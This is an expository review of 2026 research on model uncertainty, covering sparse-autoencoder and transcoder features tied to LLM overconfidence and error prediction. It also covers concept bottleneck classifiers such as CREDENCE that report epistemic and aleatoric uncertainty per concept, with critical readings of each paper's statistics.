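Reducing a model's uncertainty is not always an improvement, because in some cases the uncertainty is correct. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) used short stories to test this. For example, a pencil is in one of three boxes and the reader learns that one of them is empty, so the right answer to "Is the pencil in the blue box?" is that it might be. They searched Qwen3-4B for features related to uncertainty using transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but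 reproduce what a part of the network computes from its input. When they suppressed the top 20 features on stories that the model had answered correctly, the share of answers that expressed the uncertainty fell from 99% to 0%. Strengthening the same features corrected 32 of 34 stories in which the model had been wrongly certain.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) measures calibration with the expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. The study altered a small set of components that inflated the confidence Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct expressed in words. The error fell from 0.647 to 0.068 on one set of factual questions and from 0.626 to 0.109 on another.

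### Predicting which answers are wrong

Patel and colleagues also used the features to predict whether Llama's answer would be correct. A logistic regression on only three mixed features from layer 18 reached an AUROC of 0.787, where guessing would give 0.5. The entropy of the output scored higher, at 0.805, but computing it requires a full pass through the network, while the features are available a little over halfway through.

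*Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Harshavardhan, 2026) reports a similar result on Gemma-2-2B. Its score measures how strongly the directions of a question's active features oppose one another. On 400 factual questions, the score had an AUROC of 0.689, compared with 0.808 for the probability of the model's top token.

Patel and colleagues then let the regression decide which questions Llama should answer, much as concepts decided which images a classifier should reject. They compared it with Llama's own choices when "I don't know" was a fifth option:

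| Rule | Questions answered | Accuracy on these |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | 61.9% |
| Llama may choose "I don't know" | 91.2% | 63.7% |
| Predicted chance of being correct at least 0.3 | 89.6% | 66.0% |
| At least 0.5 | 64.4% | 75.9% |
| At least 0.6 | 52.8% | 81.3% |
| At least 0.7 | 42.8% | 86.6% |

The rise from 62% to 81% highlighted in the paper's abstract requires leaving almost half of the questions unanswered. When both methods answer a similar share of questions, the advantage over "I don't know" is only about 2 points. The comparison omits the obvious alternative, rejecting the questions with the highest entropy. That method has a higher AUROC, so it would probably have done at least as well, though AUROC does not determine accuracy at every rejection rate.

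Training a regression on both the three features and entropy would also test whether the features improve error prediction over entropy alone. If its AUROC didn't exceed 0.805, the features would be an early estimate of the entropy and not a separate source of information about errors.

### How many of the features are chance findings

Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct their significance tests for the number of features. If 10,000 features had no relation to errors, about 250 would still pass a two-sided test at p < 0.05 with a difference in the required direction. On Llama, 357 features passed the comparison for errors, including both error-only and mixed features. Patel and colleagues report testing "thousands" of features but don't give the exact number, so chance could account for a large part of the 357. Chance would also be a simple explanation of why the error-only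 features had no effect.

The gain from suppressing the mixed features does not depend on these counts, because it was measured on new questions. False positives among the 55 would more likely have weakened the gain than created it.

The boundary between the categories is less certain. A feature counts as error-only if the comparison for uncertainty is not significant, but a real relation can be too weak to detect with the available questions. When Patel and colleagues divided all the questions at the median entropy instead of leaving out the middle half, only 7.5% of Llama's error-only features stayed in that category, and most of the others became mixed. This suggests that many were related to uncertainty as well as errors. By contrast, 90.2% of the mixed features stayed mixed. Patel and colleagues argue that the stricter division isolates the purest error features, so their lack of effect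 is not an artefact of the threshold. However, if most of them are also related to uncertainty, it is hard to argue that the model represents errors and uncertainty through separate sets of features.

### What the features mean

Patel and colleagues identify numbered features whose activation is related to uncertainty, but they do not describe what any of these features responds to. A user would therefore not learn whether a question was difficult because of its negations, its legal vocabulary or two nearly identical options. The features locate the uncertainty inside the network but, like a heat map, do not explain it.

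The features could be named. The usual automated procedure, described in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), gives a second language model some texts that activate a feature and asks it to describe the feature. The second model then uses the description to predict which other texts will activate the feature. As the paper's title suggests, a feature may also respond to things its label does not cover.

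An analyst can also read the examples directly. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents a tool for this. For each feature of a text classifier, the tool shows excerpts that activate the feature, the classifier's mistakes on such texts, and how the probability of each label changes with the feature's activation. In a classifier of news articles, one feature responded to sports statistics. Adding the entropy of the label probabilities to this display would bring it close to explaining the classifier's uncertainty with concepts.

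*HalluSAE* (2026) goes further than Patel and colleagues in interpreting its features, linking two to errors in which a model substitutes a wrong number and two others to errors in which it substitutes a wrong person or thing. But a feature that predicts errors may respond mainly to the format of the question. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, using Gemma 3 models and eight multiple-choice datasets. They varied the wording of the prompt and the order of the options, then scored how strongly each feature depended on the letter of the correct answer, the prompt wording, the option order, and the topic or length of the text. They rejected any feature above the 80th percentile on any of the four scores.

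Of 711 features chosen by an adapted version of HalluSAE, 679 (95.5%) failed this test wherever they had been selected. The test is strict enough that 59% of all features would fail it if the four percentiles were independent, but the observed failure rate is still much higher.

Even the features that passed were of little use for correcting the model's answers. When Nourbakhsh and colleagues altered them in the text of the question or the options, 35 wrong answers became right and 36 right answers became wrong, in 41,280 interventions. The features corrected a larger share of wrong answers than random features did (0.189% against 0.058%), but the direction of their effects was unstable when the options were reordered. Patel and colleagues don't report testing their 55 features with reordered options, a test that would show whether the features are related to the content of the questions.

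A name is also of little use if the feature disappears when someone rephrases the question. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied SAEs that keep only a fixed number of the highest-scoring features for each token. Rare features stayed active in 65% of paraphrases in a small SAE for GPT-2, and in 58.5% in one that was four times as wide and kept more features. Common features stayed active in over 95% of paraphrases in both. Huang and colleagues mention the work of Patel and colleagues as one use that depends on this kind of reliability.

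### How much a single feature can explain

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic about individual features. For *The Confidence Manifold*, they gave language models questions about common misconceptions, each already answered correctly or incorrectly, and tried to tell from the activations whether the answer was correct. Of the 24,576 features in an SAE for GPT-2, 307 correlated with correctness after correcting for the number of tests. The strongest correlation was 0.238, so no single feature explained as much as 6% of the variance. Linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on the activations, explained over 35%. Cho and colleagues conclude that the information is spread over many features.

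Comparing the best single SAE feature with the best probe exaggerates the gap between them. A probe combines all 768 activations, so it should be compared with a combination of features. The SAE also came from layer 6, halfway through the network, because none was available for a later layer, while the best probe used layer 11, at the end. The AUROC of a probe was 0.704 at layer 6 and 0.772 at layer 11. If the layer 6 probe's scores for correct and incorrect answers follow bell curves of equal width, 0.704 corresponds to only about 13% of the variance.

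Patel and colleagues predicted errors fairly well with a combination of just three features, but they used a different model and an easier kind of question. On MMLU, output entropy was already a good predictor. On the misconceptions, the entropy of GPT-2's output had an AUROC of 0.51, close to chance, because language models tend to repeat popular errors with confidence. A probe reached 0.80 on GPT-2 and 0.92 on an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. Probes that Cho and colleagues trained to predict uncertainty instead of correctness failed to separate right answers from wrong ones. A search for features related to uncertainty would therefore probably miss these errors.

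Cho and colleagues assign rough meanings to the strongest features. Features associated with incorrect answers responded to hedging language and abstract concepts, while those associated with correct answers responded to names, numbers and specific facts. But the researchers had supplied the answers, so a hedging feature may have detected words like "perhaps" in the text, whether or not the model was uncertain.

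## Classifiers that report uncertainty concept by concept

The developers of a concept bottleneck model (CBM) name its concepts before training, whereas a feature of a sparse autoencoder gets a name only after somebody has looked at what activates it. The CBM gives a probability for each concept, so a user can see which ones are uncertain. CREDENCE, a 2026 model, reports two kinds of uncertainty for each concept. The two kinds are supposed to need different remedies, but CREDENCE's developers have not tested whether the remedies work.

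### How a concept bottleneck works

Koh and colleagues introduced CBMs in 2020. In a CBM for restaurant reviews, a concept predictor turns a review into probabilities, such as 0.9 for "good food" and 0.2 for "good service". A label predictor, usually a linear one, then uses these probabilities to classify the review as "positive", "neutral" or "negative". Training requires reviews annotated with both the concepts and the label.

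A finished classifier may not use the concepts that an analyst extracts from it. A CBM's label depends only on its concept probabilities, but these may not mean what their names suggest. Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, explain that training the concept predictor and the label predictor together often gives the best accuracy, but lets the concepts drift from their intended meanings. The probability of "good food" might then also carry information about the price. Training the concept predictor first and then freezing it reduces this problem.

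An ordinary CBM gives each concept a single probability. Probabilistic CBMs, which Eunji Kim and colleagues introduced in 2023, represent each concept by a distribution and draw samples from it. They give an uncertainty for every concept but don't divide it into epistemic and aleatoric parts.

### Two kinds of uncertainty for each concept

Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, introduced CREDENCE to make this division. It uses a pretrained language model, with its weights frozen, to encode the text. On top of this they train five small concept predictors, called heads, which differ in size and dropout rate so that they won't all make the same mistakes. If p₁, …, p₅ are the heads' probabilities for a concept and p̄ is their average, CREDENCE reports

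interval = [smallest pₕ, largest pₕ]

epistemic uncertainty = (1/5) Σ (pₕ − p̄)²

aleatoric uncertainty = σ,

where σ is the output of a separate head, trained on annotators' judgements of whether the concept was unclear. A linear classifier predicts the label from the averages.

Consider an invented review: "The ceviche slapped, and the waiter was quick, I suppose." The slang may be rare in the training data, but most readers would understand it. Readers could disagree about the waiter. CREDENCE might report:

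| Concept | Five heads | Average | Interval | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good food | 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.6 | [0.3, 0.9] | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Good service | 0.56, 0.58, 0.60, 0.62, 0.64 | 0.6 | [0.56, 0.64] | 0.0008 | 0.9 |

An ordinary CBM would report 0.6 for both concepts, and a user could not tell the two problems apart.

The intervals also give a range for the label's score. Suppose there are only two labels and the score for "positive" over "negative" is 2 × food + service − 1.5. The averages give 0.3, which is narrowly positive, but the ends of the intervals give −0.34 and 0.94, so either label is possible. Food accounts for 1.2 of the range's width of 1.28, and service for 0.08. The ambiguity of the service does not affect the range.

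The intervals are not guaranteed to contain the true probability. Their average width also grows with the number of heads, from 0.078 with three to 0.195 with twenty. Mukherjee and colleagues report a width of 0.034 for a single head, although their formula gives 0.

### How the scores relate to errors and annotators

Mukherjee and colleagues tested CREDENCE on CEBaB (restaurant reviews with concepts for food, service, ambiance and noise), HateXplain (toxic language) and GoEmotions (28 emotions). This table compares the version built on the language model RoBERTa with an ensemble of five separately trained CBMs:

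| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Correlation of epistemic uncertainty with errors | Correlation of aleatoric uncertainty with annotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB | Ensemble | 71.0% | 0.189 | 0.356 |
| CEBaB | CREDENCE | 71.6% | 0.287 | 0.785 |
| HateXplain | Ensemble | 74.2% | 0.184 | 0.271 |
| HateXplain | CREDENCE | 74.8% | 0.267 | 0.445 |
| GoEmotions | Ensemble | 47.9% | 0.052 | 0.118 |
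| GoEmotions | CREDENCE | 48.7% | 0.071 | 0.198 |

They also used SST-2, a sentiment dataset for which a language model supplied the concept labels. On this dataset, the correlation with errors was 0.342, compared with 0.274 for the ensemble.

The correlations with errors are modest. At CREDENCE's accuracy on CEBaB, a correlation of 0.287 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.68 for detecting errors, compared with about 0.62 for the ensemble. On GoEmotions, CREDENCE's AUROC is about 0.54, barely better than guessing.

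CREDENCE's correlation of 0.785 with the annotations is much stronger than the ensemble's 0.356, but CREDENCE, unlike the ensemble, was trained on this kind of annotation. When Mukherjee and colleagues removed the aleatoric head, CREDENCE's correlation also fell to 0.356. A version trained without the annotators' judgements reached 0.523, which is a fairer measure of what the design adds.

The aleatoric score also probably does not measure disagreement on CEBaB. It correlates with the share of annotators who marked a concept "unknown". If a review never mentions noise and all five annotators mark noise "unknown", that share is 100% even though they agree completely. "Unknown" made up 25% of the annotations for food and 76% of those for noise, and the correlation was strongest for noise. Reviews with high aleatoric uncertainty averaged 4.2 words, compared with 12.1 for the rest. The head may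 therefore mostly detect which concepts a review leaves out. This is useful, but a person sent the review could not fill in the missing information either.

### Choosing an action

To decide what to do with a review, Mukherjee and colleagues average each kind of uncertainty over the concepts and compare it with the median for the dataset. The four possible combinations lead to four actions, shown here with CREDENCE's accuracy on the CEBaB reviews in each group:

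| Epistemic | Aleatoric | Action | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Automate | 78.8% |
| High | Low | Collect training data | 56.6% |
| Low | High | Send to a person | 85.7% |
| High | High | Abstain | 65.3% |

In the ceviche review, the food concept needs more training data and the service concept needs a person's judgment. Averaging the two concepts gives an epistemic uncertainty of 0.02 and an aleatoric uncertainty of 0.55. If the medians were 0.004 and 0.5, both averages would be above them and CREDENCE would abstain, although neither concept is high in both kinds of uncertainty. Choosing an action for each concept would avoid this. Because its thresholds are medians, CREDENCE can also never automate more than half of the reviews, however good it becomes.

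CREDENCE was most accurate on the reviews it would send to a person. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that a person should see these reviews because people may legitimately disagree about the label, not because the model is likely to be wrong. But a company that wants to catch errors would do better to have someone read the reviews marked for data collection. The high accuracy also fits the suspicion that the aleatoric head detects missing concepts. One of the paper's examples, the one-word review "Disappointing," mentions neither the food nor the service but is obviously negative.

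No experiment tested the model after retraining it on data collected according to CREDENCE's recommendations. An accuracy of 56.6% leaves plenty of room for improvement, but some of these reviews might stay difficult however many similar ones the developers added. As with the filter for damaged images, settling this would require retraining the model with the recommended reviews and, for comparison, with an equal number of randomly chosen ones.

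Mukherjee and colleagues tested correcting concepts in a finished model by replacing the five most uncertain ones with their true values. On CEBaB, they report that accuracy rose by 6.4 percentage points when they chose concepts by epistemic uncertainty and by 18.7 when they chose by aleatoric uncertainty. They conclude that people should correct ambiguous concepts first. However, CEBaB has only four concepts, so both rules would replace all of them and should give the same gain. On SST-2, they report a gain of 19.1 points from correcting ambiguous concepts, but every version of CREDENCE already had an accuracy of at least 88.6%, so the gain could be at most 11.4 points. Without an explanation of these figures, the conclusion is not safe to rely on.

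### When both kinds rise and fall together

CREDENCE uses separate heads because the usual entropy formulas compute both kinds of uncertainty from the same predictions, and the results tend to rise and fall together. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested twelve methods on ImageNet, including Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles. The rank correlation between the epistemic and aleatoric estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for at most 0.45. When they paired two unrelated estimators, the Mahalanobis detector for epistemic uncertainty and an ordinary network's output for aleatoric, the correlation was only 0.15.

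Such high correlations undermine attempts to explain either kind of uncertainty separately. Suppose an analyst extracts concepts from the tenth of the images with the highest epistemic uncertainty, then from the tenth with the highest aleatoric uncertainty. If the two scores rank the images identically, both sets contain the same images and yield the same concepts. The analyst would then have no grounds for saying that a concept such as blur causes one kind of uncertainty rather than the other.

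*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) objects that a high correlation may simply reflect the data. It argues that a better test is whether each estimate is unrelated to the kind of uncertainty it is not meant to measure. No current method fully passes that test either. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.985 between epistemic estimates and aleatoric uncertainty for a network fine-tuned from a pretrained one, compared with 0.312 for a network trained from scratch. This is a problem for explanations of pretrained image classifiers, such as those of Roberts and colleagues.

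Estimating the two kinds of uncertainty separately does not always stop them from being correlated. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) used a different method for each, and they still rose and fell together for most samples. Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues claim that CREDENCE's two scores cannot collapse into one because they come from different parameters, but they don't report the correlation between them. It is probably not strong if all four of their accuracy figures came from the RoBERTa version, whose overall accuracy was 71.6%. In that case the four groups of reviews must have been fairly similar in size, whereas strongly correlated scores would have put nearly all the reviews in the "automate" and "abstain" groups.

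In *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models*, Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues (2026) later developed a related CBM and directly measured the correlation between its epistemic and aleatoric scores on five text datasets. The correlation was between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 for standard methods, but the training included a penalty on this same correlation. Without the penalty, it was still only 0.12 to 0.23 on CEBaB. However, in the run with default settings, the epistemic score's correlation with errors was just 0.018, so the two scores may be unrelated because the epistemic score measures nothing useful.

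The same study removed the constraint that made the two heads use different parts of the encoder's activations. The correlation then rose to 0.85 on a set of ambiguous questions, even though the heads were still separate. CREDENCE has separate heads but no such constraint, so the claim that its scores cannot collapse is too strong.

The amount of each kind of uncertainty in real data is rarely known. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) provides 13 partly synthetic datasets for which both amounts can be computed. Testing CBMs on such data would require adding concepts, but it could show whether each score measures what its name suggests.

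### The costs and what the concepts miss

A CBM needs concept labels for its training data, and expert annotation is expensive. A language model can do the labelling, but Li and Huai (2026) warn in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* that its labels may include concepts that are not there. Their method uses a separate set of images to decide how confident a label must be before the CBM trains on it. CREDENCE's aleatoric head works best with labels from several annotators, which cost even more.

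CREDENCE takes about 1.2 times as long to train as a standard CBM and 1.4 times as long to run. But it is a new classifier that explains only its own uncertainty, so a company that already uses another classifier would not learn why that one is uncertain.

The reported uncertainty also covers only the listed concepts. If a review complains mainly about the price, all five heads may agree about the food, service, ambiance and noise, and the intervals will be narrow. The output would not show that the review's main subject was missing.

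The epistemic uncertainty also doesn't cover how the concepts are combined into a label, because the five heads only predict concepts and a single linear classifier combines them. Reviews that praise the food and condemn the service often had high epistemic uncertainty, which Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues attribute to heads disagreeing about how to combine the two. But if all five heads were sure that the food was good and the service bad, the epistemic uncertainty would be low even if the labels were tied.

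### Returning a set of labels

The 2025 model of Zhang and colleagues measures uncertainty at this later stage. For each class it learns a prototype, a list of ones and zeros for the concepts that should be present or absent. The distance between an image and a class is

d = Σ |cₖ − pₖ|,

where cₖ is the predicted probability of concept k and pₖ its value in the prototype. Each term gives one concept's share of the mismatch. If the Samoyed prototype requires a white coat and no spots, and an image scores 0.9 and 0.5 on these, the distance is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, most of it from the spots.

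The model returns every label whose distance is below a threshold, so the returned set may contain one label, several or none. Separate labelled images determine the threshold, so that the set should contain the right label in, for example, 90% of cases. This guarantee holds on average and assumes that new images come from the same source as the labelled ones.

For the white wolf, a model that knew only dog breeds could return an empty set, which would be a better answer than "Samoyed". But an empty set does not show why the model rejected every label. A concept with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.5 to the distance from every class, whether the class's prototype has a one or a zero for that concept. A blurred Samoyed with ten such concepts would therefore be at least 5 away from every breed, and the model might reject every label, as it did for the wolf. CREDENCE is designed to distinguish these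 two cases, but it can use only the concepts on its list.
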